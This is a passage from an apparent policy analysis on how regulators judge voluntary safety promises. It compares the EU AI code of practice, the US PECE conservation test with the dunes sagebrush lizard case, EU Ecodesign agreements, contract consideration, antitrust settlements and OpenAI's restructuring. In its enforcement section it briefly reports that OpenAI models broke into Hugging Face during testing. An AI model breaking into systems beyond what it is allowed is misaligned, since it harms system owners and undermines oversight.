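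The Commission published its adequacy opinion on 1 August 2025. It examined whether the code's twelve commitments matched the legal duties, whether the objectives were clear and whether companies had practical tools, such as a standard form for documenting a model. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, it concluded that the code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55. The duties took effect only the next day, so the Commission could not have examined any results.

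The Commission also acknowledged that the code has no formal performance indicators, but considered its reporting commitments adequate for now. Article 56 called for indicators only "as appropriate", though the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had included examples. Without indicators, the AI Office will find it harder to tell whether a company is achieving the code's objectives or only following its procedures. The opinion leaves room for correction, since the Commission can reassess the code later and the AI Office is expected to coordinate updates at least every two years.

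Parts of the code are also open to interpretation. Its eighth commitment requires companies to give "appropriate resources" to the people who manage large-scale risks, and to promote a "healthy risk culture". More than a year after the adequacy opinion, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still examining how companies should interpret this commitment. It concludes that the part on who is responsible for what most needs clarification, and offers a detailed checklist for it. Such a checklist is one way to give vague words a definite meaning without rewriting the code.

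### Signatories and the duty underneath

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, but it joined a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content in 2026, according to StartupCafe's *Noi obligații AI Act au intrat în vigoare din 2 august 2026* (2026).

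A company that declines to sign the code must still meet all its duties under the Act. xAI must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, and Meta must do so for all its duties. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes that even following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A coverage test was a defensible choice because the legal duties remain, so the regulator can still demand more if the code's measures turn out to be weak. If the Commission had rejected the code in August 2025, the duties would still have applied from the next day, though with less detail. In Australia, by contrast, the Commissioner's refusal left the two sectors without the new protections until the binding standards were ready. The Commission assessed only whether the code was a good way to comply with a law, so its opinion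 isn't evidence that a similar code would be adequate in a country with no such duties.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not penalise a company for breaching these duties. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 for newer models and will extend in August 2027 to models that were already on the market when the duties took effect. The Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and require corrections, and in serious cases it can restrict a model's availability in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began.

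The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set asked about model security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

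An incident at one of those companies had already shown the limits of a coverage test. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, on the Chinese business news site Yicai). The Act requires companies to report serious incidents, and the Commission had found that the code covers this duty. Benifei's complaint doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the code, but a reviewer who only compares the code with the Act can't tell whether the reports arrive. The answers to the AI Office's requests could provide the first systematic evidence on such questions, but outsiders can use it only if the Office publishes it.

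## How do existing laws test a promise offered in place of a rule?

The EU accepted its code of practice knowing that the AI Act's duties would still apply. But under two older regimes, a regulator that accepts a promise does not impose the rule. One protects endangered species in the United States, and the other sets environmental standards for products sold in the EU. Both regimes use written tests to decide whether a promise is good enough.

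### The US test for conservation promises

Under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, the US Fish and Wildlife Service decides whether to list a species as endangered, meaning in danger of extinction in all or a significant part of its range, or as threatened, meaning likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. The National Marine Fisheries Service does the same for marine species. Killing, harming or capturing an animal on the endangered list is illegal in most circumstances, and federal agencies must make sure that the projects they fund or authorise are unlikely to threaten the species' survival. Companies and landowners can therefore gain a lot by protecting a species well enough that it doesn't need to be listed.

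The Act requires the two agencies to take protective efforts into account, but they may have to decide while a plan exists only on paper. Courts had already ruled against them in cases involving conservation efforts for the coho salmon and the Barton Springs salamander when, in March 2003, the agencies announced their Policy for Evaluation of Conservation Efforts (PECE) in the Federal Register. The policy covers efforts that have not started or are too recent to have shown results. An agency can count such an effort only if it is sufficiently certain that people will carry out the effort and that the effort will work.

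Both conditions matter because an effort with a 90% chance of going ahead, and a 70% chance of working if it does, has only a 63% chance of helping the species. The agencies required a "high level of certainty" but never set a numerical standard for it, although one commenter suggested one.

To judge whether people will carry out a plan, the agencies consider whether:

1. the plan names who will do the work, and the staff, money and other resources they need;
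2. it describes their legal authority to do the work and their commitment to go ahead;
3. it describes any legal procedures that must come first, such as an environmental review, and shows that these do not rule out a commitment;
4. the parties are highly likely to get the permits and permissions they need;
5. the plan states how much voluntary participation it needs, and the parties are highly likely to get it;
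6. any laws or regulations that the plan depends on are already in place;
7. the parties are highly likely to get the necessary funding;
8. the plan has a schedule with a completion date for each stage;
9. all the parties have approved it.

Some commenters proposed softening this list so that a plan need only explain how its parties would find participants, raise money or fix gaps in the law. The agencies replied that an explanation alone would not make them certain enough. On funding, for example, they thought the parties should have at least the first year's money assured and documents showing a commitment to obtain the rest. The agencies did not require a good track record, because that would have counted against newcomers, but they were willing to consider one.

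Six more factors concern whether the plan will work. The plan should describe the threats to the species and how it reduces them, set objectives with dates, and lay out the necessary steps in detail. It should identify scientifically valid quantities for judging whether it is meeting its objectives, with a standard for each. It should provide for monitoring and reporting on progress, and for *adaptive management*, which means changing methods as results come in.

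An agency can weigh these 15 factors differently in different cases and can consider others. Several commenters criticised the policy for not requiring participants to take on binding obligations. The agencies answered that they would still need a high level of certainty, and that any later failure would count as new information and might lead them to reconsider.

### Late promises, later checks and a missing amount

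In the Federal Register notice, the agencies warned that agreements made just before or after a proposal to list a species "often have little chance of affecting the outcome". Legal deadlines may leave too little time for public comment on a late plan, and its supporters have had less opportunity to show that it will work. Some threats are also too imminent or complex for any new plan to remove them in time. The agencies said they would still consider any plan that arrived while a proposal was under review.

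An agency that decides against a listing partly because of a plan must keep track of how the plan is going. It must re-evaluate the species, and consider starting the listing process, if any of four things happens:

- the parties fail to carry out the plan on schedule;
- they fail to achieve its objectives;
- they fail to adapt the plan to a growing threat or to new information about threats;
- the agency receives other new information suggesting that the species' status may have changed.

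None of these events automatically leads to a listing, and the parties face no penalty for causing one. The agencies also wrote that they do not base a decision on their ability to change it later, so a plan has to be convincing when they decide.

PECE does not specify how much conservation is enough. The agencies argued that species and their circumstances vary too much for a general standard. A plan can therefore satisfy every factor and still not prevent a listing, for instance because it covers only a small part of the species' range. The standard comes from the Act's definitions of "endangered" and "threatened". If a species meets either definition on the day of the decision, the agency must proceed with a listing, however good the plan is.

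One commenter argued that a plan should count only if the law gave the species at least as much protection as a listing would. The agencies disagreed because, in their view, a species that no longer meets the definitions does not need equivalent protection. They compare its expected condition with a level of danger fixed by statute, so they don't have to estimate what a listing would have achieved. This works only because Congress defined the danger in advance.

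### The dunes sagebrush lizard

The dunes sagebrush lizard lives only among the sand dunes and low shinnery oaks of south-eastern New Mexico and western Texas. Its range lies in the Permian Basin, one of the busiest oil and gas regions in the United States. By 2004, surveys in New Mexico had found the lizard gone from areas where people had removed the oaks. The Fish and Wildlife Service proposed to list it as endangered in December 2010.

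According to the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Defenders of Wildlife v. Jewell* (2016), the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had found the existing protections for the dunes sagebrush lizard inadequate. A federal land-use plan in New Mexico allowed exceptions and had no schedule or planned monitoring. Some private landowners and companies in New Mexico had signed voluntary agreements to protect the habitat, but no one in Texas had. The Service thought that oil and gas operators needed to enrol throughout the lizard's range.

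The state of Texas, oil companies, landowners and farming interests then worked with the Service on a plan for the Texas habitat. Companies that joined would avoid building in lizard habitat where they could, and would have to make up for any damage by restoring or improving habitat elsewhere. The plan capped habitat loss at 1% in the first three years, and the Service could later raise the cap to as much as 10% over the plan's 30 years. In return, the government assured participants that it would not impose further restrictions on their enrolled land if it listed the lizard after all.

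In June 2012 the Service withdrew its proposal. It calculated that conservation measures now covered 95% of the habitat in New Mexico and 71% in Texas. It had also reconsidered the federal land-use plan and learned of 28 more Texas sites where the lizard lived. The voluntary agreements were still critical to the decision, because the Service expected oil and gas development to keep threatening the lizard without them.

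The Texas plan was the kind of late agreement that PECE warns about, because its supporters developed it after the Service had proposed the listing. It succeeded partly because they had learned from the proposal what was missing. The Service could also point to similar agreements in New Mexico, where enrolment had reached 83%, and to two large operators that had joined both schemes. New Mexico's experience gave the Service some evidence about how the Texas plan would perform, although a different state with different landowners might not have produced the same results.

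### What the court reviewed

Two conservation groups, Defenders of Wildlife and the Center for Biological Diversity, challenged the withdrawal. They lost in a district court and again in March 2016 in the federal appeals court in Washington. The appeals court considered only whether the Service had reasonably applied its own policy to the Texas plan. Judges in such cases presume that the agency acted validly, and they uphold its factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. They don't decide whether they would have made the same choice.

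The groups also argued that unenforceable promises cannot stand in for the "existing regulatory mechanisms" named in the Act. Of their arguments, this one probably matters most for voluntary commitments in general, but the appeals court did not rule on it. The court held that the groups had given up the point by telling the district court that they were not challenging the policy itself. The ruling therefore leaves open whether PECE is consistent with the Act.

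On the points it did consider, the court gave the Service a lot of room:

- *Participation.* The plan did not state how much enrolment it needed, as PECE's fifth factor requires. The court accepted the Service's earlier view that participation across most of the habitat would be enough. Companies had already enrolled 71% of the Texas habitat and paid more than $773,000 in fees.
- *Schedule.* The plan had no schedule as such. The court accepted that the limits on habitat loss at three and 30 years did a similar job.
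- *The limit on losses.* The groups argued that a limit is useless if it allows as much drilling as would have happened anyway. The court was willing to assume that the Service had based the limit on the maximum potential development. It upheld the plan because nobody knew how large a patch of habitat the lizard needed, and because participants also had to avoid damage where possible.
- *Secrecy.* Texas law kept the location of enrolled land confidential, along with what each company had agreed to do. The Service received only combined figures for each area of dunes. The court deferred to its judgment that these were detailed enough, and noted that it could revoke the whole plan's permit if the Texas administrator did not monitor companies properly.

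The third objection was that a limit set at the highest level of drilling anyone expected would not by itself change what companies did. PECE has no factor for whether a commitment requires additional effort, so the groups had to present their complaint as one about effectiveness.

The groups also raised more detailed objections too late. One was that a company could receive half of the credit for restoring habitat before anyone knew whether the lizards had benefited. The court doubted that it had to consider this objection, but added that companies had to complete the restoration work before they damaged any habitat.

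The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Texas plan "may not be foolproof, but neither is every regulatory regime." The ruling shows that the Service's decision was defensible on the evidence available in 2012, but not that the plan was adequate, because the court let the Service decide how much habitat the lizard needed and how closely the companies had to be monitored.

### What happened to the promise and the rule

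Texas rescinded its plan in 2018, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Aims to Keep Dunes Sagebrush Lizards Protected in Texas, New Mexico* (2026). The Center, one of the losing groups in 2016, petitioned for a listing again and sued in 2022 to get a decision. The Service listed the lizard as endangered in May 2024, about six years after the Texas plan ended.

That delay is evidence against relying on later checks. The groups had warned the court that the Service might lack the resources to restart the listing process. The court called this speculation, because the Service had promised to reconsider if things went badly and could make an emergency listing. The Service had the power to act, but according to the Center, getting a listing took a petition and a lawsuit.

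In 2024 the Service concluded that the lizard was already "functionally extinct" across 47% of its range (Sonner, 2024, *Endangered Listing For Lizard Could Slow Drilling In New Mexico, W. Texas*). Much of that loss may have happened before 2012, so the figure doesn't measure the damage done while the Texas plan was in force. The Service also found that existing oil, gas and sand-mining sites would keep harming the lizard even if the industries never expanded. In 2012 it had believed enough habitat remained, provided that new development stayed out of it. If its later view is right, companies could have kept every promise in the Texas plan and the lizard would still have been in danger. The mistake would then have been about how much protection the lizard needed, which PECE does not address.

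New threats had also grown. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *service lists dunes sagebrush lizard* (2024) names sand mining and a changing climate among the main threats, alongside oil and gas development. Neither sand mining nor climate plays a part in the 2016 ruling. Oil companies use the sand for fracking, so a plan focused on where they drilled could have missed the damage their drilling caused through sand mining.

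The listing did not last either. Texas sued in September 2024, and in 2026 the Trump administration settled instead of defending the listing. The Service conceded that its analysis of habitat restoration had been incomplete and possibly inaccurate, according to FOX 7 Austin's *West Texas lizard loses endangered-species protections after court ruling* (2026). WTOP News' *Paxton lawsuit prompts end of federal endangered species protection for Texas lizard* (2026) reports that the settlement of 21 July cancelled the listing and that the Service expects to complete a new assessment within two years.

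The Center for Biological Diversity tried to join the case in 2025, but the court refused on the grounds that the government would defend the listing. The Center appealed in August and is contesting that refusal in the Fifth Circuit. In September, the same appeals court let two environmental groups join a similar case about the lesser prairie chicken. According to Briseño (2026), in *5th Circ. Says Enviro Groups Timely In Prairie-Chicken Fight*, they asked to join after the administration had made clear that it would stop defending that bird's listing.

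The Texas plan lasted about six years, and the binding rule that eventually replaced it lasted about two. Anyone comparing a promise with a rule as enforced should allow for the chance that a later government will abandon the rule. Unlike ending the plan, cancelling the listing required the government to admit an error and get a judge's approval, and the government must now publish a new finding.

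### The EU test for industry agreements

The European Union's *Directive 2009/125/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), usually called the Ecodesign Directive, let the European Commission set environmental requirements for products that affect energy use. The Commission normally did this by regulation. Under Article 17, an industry could propose its own measure as an alternative, and Annex VIII listed nine criteria for judging the proposal:

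- *Openness.* Companies from outside the EU must be able to take part in preparing the measure and carrying it out.
- *Added value.* The measure must improve the products' overall environmental performance by more than business as usual would.
- *Representativeness.* The companies taking part must represent a large majority of the industry.
- *Quantified and staged objectives.* The measure must set clear targets from a well-defined baseline, with interim targets if it covers a long period. There must be an affordable and credible way to check them.
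- *Involvement of civil society.* The industry must publish the measure and its monitoring reports, and invite comments from governments, environmental groups and consumers' associations.
- *Monitoring and reporting.* The monitoring system must include independent inspectors, and the Commission decides whether the industry has met its objectives.
- *Cost-effectiveness.* The cost of running the measure, especially the monitoring, must be in proportion to its objectives and to the cost of other policies.
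- *Sustainability.* The measure must serve the Directive's wider aims, which include protecting consumers' health and economic interests.
- *Incentive compatibility.* The Commission must consider whether market pressure, taxes or national laws push companies in the opposite direction.

The Commission adopted guidelines on these criteria in 2016. The Commission working document that contains them, *Guidelines on self-regulation measures concluded by industry*, sets numerical thresholds for two of the criteria. Signatories must account for at least 80% of the units sold in the EU, and an independent body must confirm this before they propose the measure and every two years afterwards. If a company's departure may bring their share below 80%, the signatories must commission a new report within 45 days. At least 90% of each signatory's units must meet the requirements, and the measure should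 set a date by which all models will comply.

If signatories sell 80% of the products and 90% of those comply, a voluntary agreement guarantees good performance for only 72% of the market. A regulation would apply to every product, though some companies would probably break it.

The Commission also had to compare the measure with the regulation it would displace. The industry carried much of the burden of proof, because it had to show with third-party data that its measure was likely to achieve the Directive's objectives more quickly or cheaply than mandatory requirements would. The working document is inconsistent about whether the measure had to be both quicker and cheaper. It summarises the Directive as requiring "more quickly or at lesser expense", but its own conditions for recognition require both.

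If the Commission recognised a measure, it would not regulate as long as the measure met its objectives. If monitoring or complaints revealed problems, it could reassess the measure and propose mandatory requirements.

### Printers and copiers

Manufacturers of printers and copiers signed such an agreement in 2011, and the Commission recognised it in 2013. In April 2021 the industry proposed a new version. The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), reviewed the literature and consulted companies and other interested groups to find out whether the proposal met the criteria. The JRC's *The Voluntary Agreement for Imaging Equipment* (2022) concluded that the new version was unlikely to achieve the policy objectives faster or at lower cost than mandatory requirements.

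The JRC reached this verdict by comparing the proposal with a regulation, so the proposal could have made printers better than they would otherwise have been and still failed. The industry also could not rely on the recognition of an earlier agreement. It had to make its case again, when the Commission could compare the new proposal with up-to-date mandatory requirements.

The assessment took 13 months from the proposal to the JRC's final report. Speed is one of the main reasons to prefer an agreement to a regulation, but the time a regulator spends checking the industry's claims reduces that advantage. If the regulator then rejects the agreement, it still has to prepare the regulation.

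The Ecodesign for Sustainable Products Regulation, which replaced the Directive in 2024, still allows self-regulation and makes the 80% market share a condition in the law itself.

### How the two tests differ

| | PECE | Ecodesign criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | The level of danger defined in the Endangered Species Act | The mandatory requirements that the measure would displace |
| Additional effort | Not required | Required, as "added value" |
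| Participation | Enough for the plan to work, with no fixed figure | At least 80% of the market |
| Targets | Objectives with dates and measurable quantities, weighed case by case | Quantified targets, with interim ones for long periods |
| Evidence that companies will act | Detailed factors on staff, authority, funding and schedule | Mainly independent inspection and reporting |
| If the promise fails | The agency reconsiders a listing | The Commission reassesses and can propose a regulation |

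PECE tests more thoroughly whether a promise is dependable. The Ecodesign criteria contain little about whether signatories have the money or authority to do what they promise, perhaps because a manufacturer that designs its own products usually has both. They are stricter about whether the promise is worth having. Their comparison with mandatory requirements comes close to an equal-result standard, and their added-value criterion excludes promises to do what companies would have done anyway.

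It makes sense that PECE has no such rule, because the Fish and Wildlife Service is trying to predict whether a species will survive. A landowner who would have protected the habitat anyway helps the species as much as one who acts to prevent a listing. But a government deciding whether to give up a binding rule in return for a promise needs to know how much the promise adds to what the company would have done anyway.

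Neither regime requires companies to turn their promise into an enforceable contract. Both rely mainly on the regulator's power to go back to the binding rule. The lizard case shows that this depends heavily on whether the regulator is willing and able to act.

### Which factors work for AI?

Most of PECE's factors on implementation don't require measuring risk, so a reviewer could apply them to AI developers with few changes. For example, the sample promise to test models for help with biological weapons doesn't specify a team, a budget, a start date, or whether the testers have the authority to delay a release. In a page or two, a developer could name the team, guarantee its first year's funding and computing time, identify who can stop a release, and set a date for the first test. If it refused, a reviewer would have good reason to doubt the promise.

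The warning about late agreements also applies to AI promises such as the access agreements that Google, Microsoft and xAI made a day after reports of a possible mandatory review. Companies that promise this late have had little time to show that they will keep their word. The timing doesn't prove that a promise is empty, since the Texas plan also came late and still attracted many participants. A reviewer could look for a similar scheme with a longer record, as the Service did in New Mexico. The testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in 2024 might serve if the government published more about them.

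Publication and independent inspection are just as easy to require of AI developers. The US framework of August 2026 would fail the Ecodesign criterion on civil society because the government has refused to release the framework's text. Some test results do need to stay secret. The Texas plan offers a partial compromise. The public regulator received combined figures and a separate administrator checked each company, but outsiders could not check individual companies.

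Market share is a poor guide to whether an AI agreement covers enough developers. Wasted electricity adds up across millions of printers, so an agreement covering 80% of sales can deliver most of the possible savings, but a single AI model could cause a catastrophe. If nine developers test their models carefully and a tenth, with only 1% of the market, releases one that helps people make biological weapons, the agreement has failed. A rule that 90% of each company's products must comply has the same problem, because a developer could leave out its most dangerous model. A better requirement would cover every model above a set level of capability, whoever made it.

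The Ecodesign criterion of incentive compatibility is easy to apply, but AI developers would do badly on it. Under it, conflicting market pressure is a reason to doubt that a measure will work, and developers are under constant pressure to release models before their rivals do. A reviewer could reasonably demand more evidence of commitment from AI developers than from printer manufacturers, whose customers save money when a printer uses less electricity.

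The factors that depend on measurable targets are much harder to apply to AI. A laboratory can measure how much electricity a printer uses, compare that with last year's model and set a lower figure for next year, but no instrument measures how likely an AI model is to contribute to a catastrophe. Developers can set precise targets for the steps they take, and the promise to hold back any model that fails a 200-hour test by outside biologists satisfies PECE's requirement for a quantity and a standard. But nobody knows how far keeping this promise would reduce the chance of an attack, so a reviewer can't compare its effect with that of a law that lets a regulator block releases.

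Added value is difficult for the same reason. A developer can show that its testers spent 500 hours on a new model and only 200 on the previous one, but the new model may be more dangerous, and the extra hours may not make up for that. The Ecodesign criterion requires the product itself to perform better, which is a stricter test than whether the manufacturer did more work.

When the important quantity is hard to measure, reviewers tend to use one that is easier to count. In the lizard's case, the Service relied heavily on the percentage of habitat enrolled, although it didn't know how much habitat the lizard needed. The equivalent for AI would be the percentage of models tested or the number of companies that had signed. These figures are useful because a promise that covers few models can't achieve much. But a high figure shows only that many companies are taking part, and the tests may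 still be too weak to find a dangerous model.

The lack of a measure of risk matters most when a reviewer must decide how much safety effort is enough. PECE doesn't need to set that level because the Endangered Species Act defines the danger that a plan must prevent. No US federal statute defines such a danger for AI models. A reviewer using only PECE's factors could find that a developer had the staff, money and authority to carry out its promise, but still have no basis for deciding whether the promise was large enough. A developer could even pass more easily by promising less, since a small promise is easier to fund and to finish on schedule. To prevent this, a legislature would have to either define an unacceptable level of danger before letting regulators accept promises, or tell them to compare each promise with a specific draft rule.

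## What does a reviewer lose when there is no price and no counterparty?

Courts usually avoid deciding whether what each side promises in a contract is enough. They leave that to the parties, because each had a reason to refuse a bad deal. When an AI developer makes a safety promise on its own, no other party can refuse it, so the reviewer has to judge whether the promise is enough.

### Why courts don't weigh bargains

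In English and American law, a promise usually binds only if the other side gives something for it, which lawyers call *consideration*. This can be an act, a promise in return or an agreement not to do something. *Restatement of the Law of Contracts of the American Law Institute* (Williams, 1931) reproduces the general rule that an informal promise creates no legal duty without consideration. A safety pledge on a company's website would often not be legally binding, because no one gave the company anything for it.

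Courts don't generally ask whether consideration is "adequate", meaning worth as much as the promise. Under section 79 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's later summary of US law, the two sides need not exchange equal values. In the best-known English example, Nestlé offered a record to anyone who sent it money and three chocolate wrappers, as Australian Contract Law's *Chappel v Nestle* recounts. The House of Lords held that the wrappers were part of the consideration even though they had no economic value in themselves, according to LawTeacher's *Chappell and Co v Nestle Ltd*.

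CALI's casebook chapter *Adequacy Doctrine* features a harsher American case, Batsakis v. Demotsis. A woman in wartime Greece promised to pay $2,000 for drachmas that she later said were worth $25, and a Texas court enforced the promise in 1949.

Courts show this restraint, according to Clark in *Exception In Exchange Of Fixed Values*, because they can't determine what value the parties attached to the things they exchanged. That reason doesn't apply where the law fixes both values. An Indiana court, for example, refused to enforce a promise of $600 in exchange for one cent.

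Courts also examine a bargain more closely when something suggests that a party could not protect itself. Clark notes in *Adequacy Of Consideration* that a grossly unequal exchange can support a claim of fraud or undue influence. LibreTexts' *Legal Sufficiency* describes an option, bought for a nominal dollar, to take phosphate rock from a widow's land for ten years at a quarter of the going rate. The Restatement uses it as an example of an unfair bargain that a dollar cannot support. In *Principles of Consideration*, the contract scholar Melvin Eisenberg urged courts to go further and openly review certain kinds of bargain for fairness.

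An agreed price is good evidence of value only if both sides were informed, free to refuse and looking after their own interests. The woman in Batsakis may have had little freedom to refuse, so her promise to pay $2,000 is weak evidence of what the drachmas were worth.

### What a price and a counterparty add

Suppose a company sells a factory for $80 million. The seller presumably valued it at no more than that, and the buyer at no less. A reviewer can infer both from the price without inspecting the factory.

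If a developer promises safety tests that will cost it $2 million, the reviewer can infer that the developer expects to gain at least that much from the promise, perhaps through a better reputation or by avoiding a law. But the tests could still be worth nothing to the public.

A counterparty can reject vague wording and ask for more before it signs. After signing, it can check whether the other side is keeping the promise, sue if it isn't, and refuse to agree to changes. What it gives in return doesn't have to be money. For example, a government agency that settles a lawsuit gives up its chance of winning in court.

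The agency's agreement is also evidence of the settlement's value. Suppose the agency has a 50% chance of winning a remedy worth 10 units and would spend the equivalent of 1 unit on a trial. It can expect 4 units from a trial, so it should accept any settlement worth more than that. A settlement worth 5 units is better than the agency could expect in court, though a reviewer might think it had given away half of what it wanted. The strength of this evidence depends on how accurate the agency's estimates are and how loyal it is to the public.

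### Four kinds of promise

| Promise | Price? | Counterparty? | What the deal tells a reviewer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A merging company sells a business to a buyer | Yes | Yes | What the business is worth to each side | Whether the sale protects customers |
| A company settles an antitrust case with an agency | No | Yes | The agency preferred the settlement to a trial | Whether the agency judged well |
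| A company pledges to buy and cancel emission allowances | Yes | No | What the pledge costs | Whether the company will go on doing it |
| An AI developer promises safety tests | No | No | The developer expects to gain from the promise | What the tests are worth and whether it will run them |

Competition authorities often let companies merge on condition that they sell part of the business to a rival. The buyer pays for it, inspects the accounts and can sue if the seller hid something. The authority still has to approve the buyer, because a buyer can misjudge its own interests and has no duty to protect shoppers. When the US supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway merged in 2015, a small chain called Haggen bought 146 of their stores and filed for bankruptcy that September.

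An emission allowance is a tradable permit, typically to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. Suppose a company pledges to buy 10,000 a year for ten years and cancel them unused. At €70 each, the pledge costs €700,000 a year. The price also shows roughly what other companies would have to spend to cut one more tonne. A reviewer can confirm the cancellations in a public registry. But the sellers have no further stake in the pledge, so if the company stops after three years, nobody can demand that it continue for the other seven.

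A developer's promise to test whether its models could help someone develop biological weapons has neither a price nor a counterparty. Nobody else had to agree to the wording, and adding up the testers' salaries and computing costs would show only what the developer spent.

### Why courts defer to antitrust settlements

Antitrust settlements have no price, yet courts rarely reject them. Under the US Tunney Act of 1974, a judge must decide that a settlement with the Justice Department is in the public interest before approving it. Congress passed the Act after suspicions that political pressure had influenced the Nixon administration's settlement with the conglomerate ITT. The Department must publish each proposed settlement, explain it and respond to public comments.

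In 1994 the Justice Department sued Microsoft and filed a settlement at the same time. Microsoft agreed to stop charging computer makers a fee for every machine they shipped, whether or not it contained Microsoft's operating system. Judge Stanley Sporkin refused to approve the settlement, partly because it ignored practices the Department had left out of its complaint.

The federal appeals court in Washington overruled him in *United States v. Microsoft* (1995). It held that a judge may not look beyond the complaint to claims that the government chose not to bring. The judge should confirm only that the settlement is "within the reaches of the public interest", not that it is the best one available. The court added that a remedy may look weak because the government's case was weak. A judge who has heard no evidence is in a poor position to second-guess the Department about the strength of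 its case.

The court still let judges insist on terms clear enough to enforce, and judges might hesitate to approve the settlement if outsiders said it would harm them. In 2004 Congress amended the Act because it thought some courts had become too deferential.

The Department also acted as a counterparty after signing the settlement. In 1997 it went back to court, arguing that Microsoft had broken the settlement by making computer makers take its web browser along with Windows 95. It lost on appeal in 1998, largely because the settlement allowed Microsoft to develop "integrated products". A counterparty can enforce only the terms it agreed to, but the Department also had the power to bring a new case, and it had filed a broader one before the appeal was decided.

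In the EU's leading case, Alrosa, a Russian producer, had agreed to sell rough diamonds worth $800 million a year to De Beers, the largest producer. The European Commission suspected that this would restrict competition. The two companies offered to cut the sales in stages to $275 million a year. After other companies objected, the Commission asked for more, and De Beers alone promised to stop buying from Alrosa from 2009. The Commission made that promise binding in 2006, so it could fine De Beers for breaking it.

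Alrosa sued, and a lower court agreed that the Commission should have considered something less drastic. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice reversed that ruling in *Commission v Alrosa*. It held that companies offering commitments knowingly accept that these may go further than what the Commission could have imposed. The Commission had to check that the commitments met its concerns and that the companies had not offered a milder solution that also met them. Judges should intervene only if the Commission had made an obvious error.

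Alrosa complained that a promise was too strict, while Judge Sporkin thought one was too weak, so the two rulings protect agencies from opposite criticisms. Both rulings depend on an agency having investigated, decided what it wanted and been free to refuse the promise. If nobody has done that for an AI developer's promise, a court has no judgment about what to bargain for that it could defer to.

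### The financial terms of OpenAI's restructuring

A banker could value some terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, but nobody could value the others. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and in December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a company that the nonprofit would no longer oversee.

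The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. The company would be a *public benefit corporation*, a business that must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object.

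The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. KPBS (2025) valued that share at $130 billion, which implies the whole company was worth $500 billion. Delaware hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California relied on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit, provided OpenAI had left out no important facts.

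Critics disputed the amount. More than 50 organisations had petitioned California to protect charitable assets worth up to $300 billion, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. Investors' prices couldn't settle the dispute, because they show what a share is worth but not how many shares the nonprofit should get for the rights it gave up. For example, the old structure capped investors' profits, and the value of removing that cap depends on how likely OpenAI is to become enormously profitable.

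Still, the two sides could argue about a dollar value for the stake, while no market produces a similar figure for the safety terms. The stake's value has also changed with events. In September 2026, advocates who had opposed the restructuring valued it at close to $200 billion in Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026). A later funding round valued the company at $1.25 trillion, below the $1.4 trillion it had first sought, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*.

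### The safety terms

The main text of California's agreement is the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). It includes these terms:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce risks. It can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
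- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings.
- Within a year, at least one other director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a loss of its sole right to appoint directors.

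Delaware secured similar terms. Its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had set out to ensure that the safety mission came first, that the nonprofit kept control and that it was treated fairly. Moelis could help with the financial side of fair treatment, but Jennings's announcement mentions no technical expert on AI safety.

The attorneys general judged the safety terms mainly by negotiating them, and how good the result looks depends on the baseline. The terms are stricter than OpenAI's original plan, which Not For Private Gain pointed out would have given the nonprofit no explicit connection to AI safety. They are also stricter than the ordinary rules for a public benefit corporation, whose board decides how to weigh competing interests, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. But the advocates called the restructuring "a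 major loss for the public" compared with the structure OpenAI already had.

The terms determine who makes safety decisions and on what grounds, but none of them sets an acceptable level of risk, so at most they show a suitable design. The rule that directors may consider only the mission also leaves room for interpretation, because a director could argue in good faith that humanity benefits most if OpenAI releases its models quickly.

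### Who can enforce them

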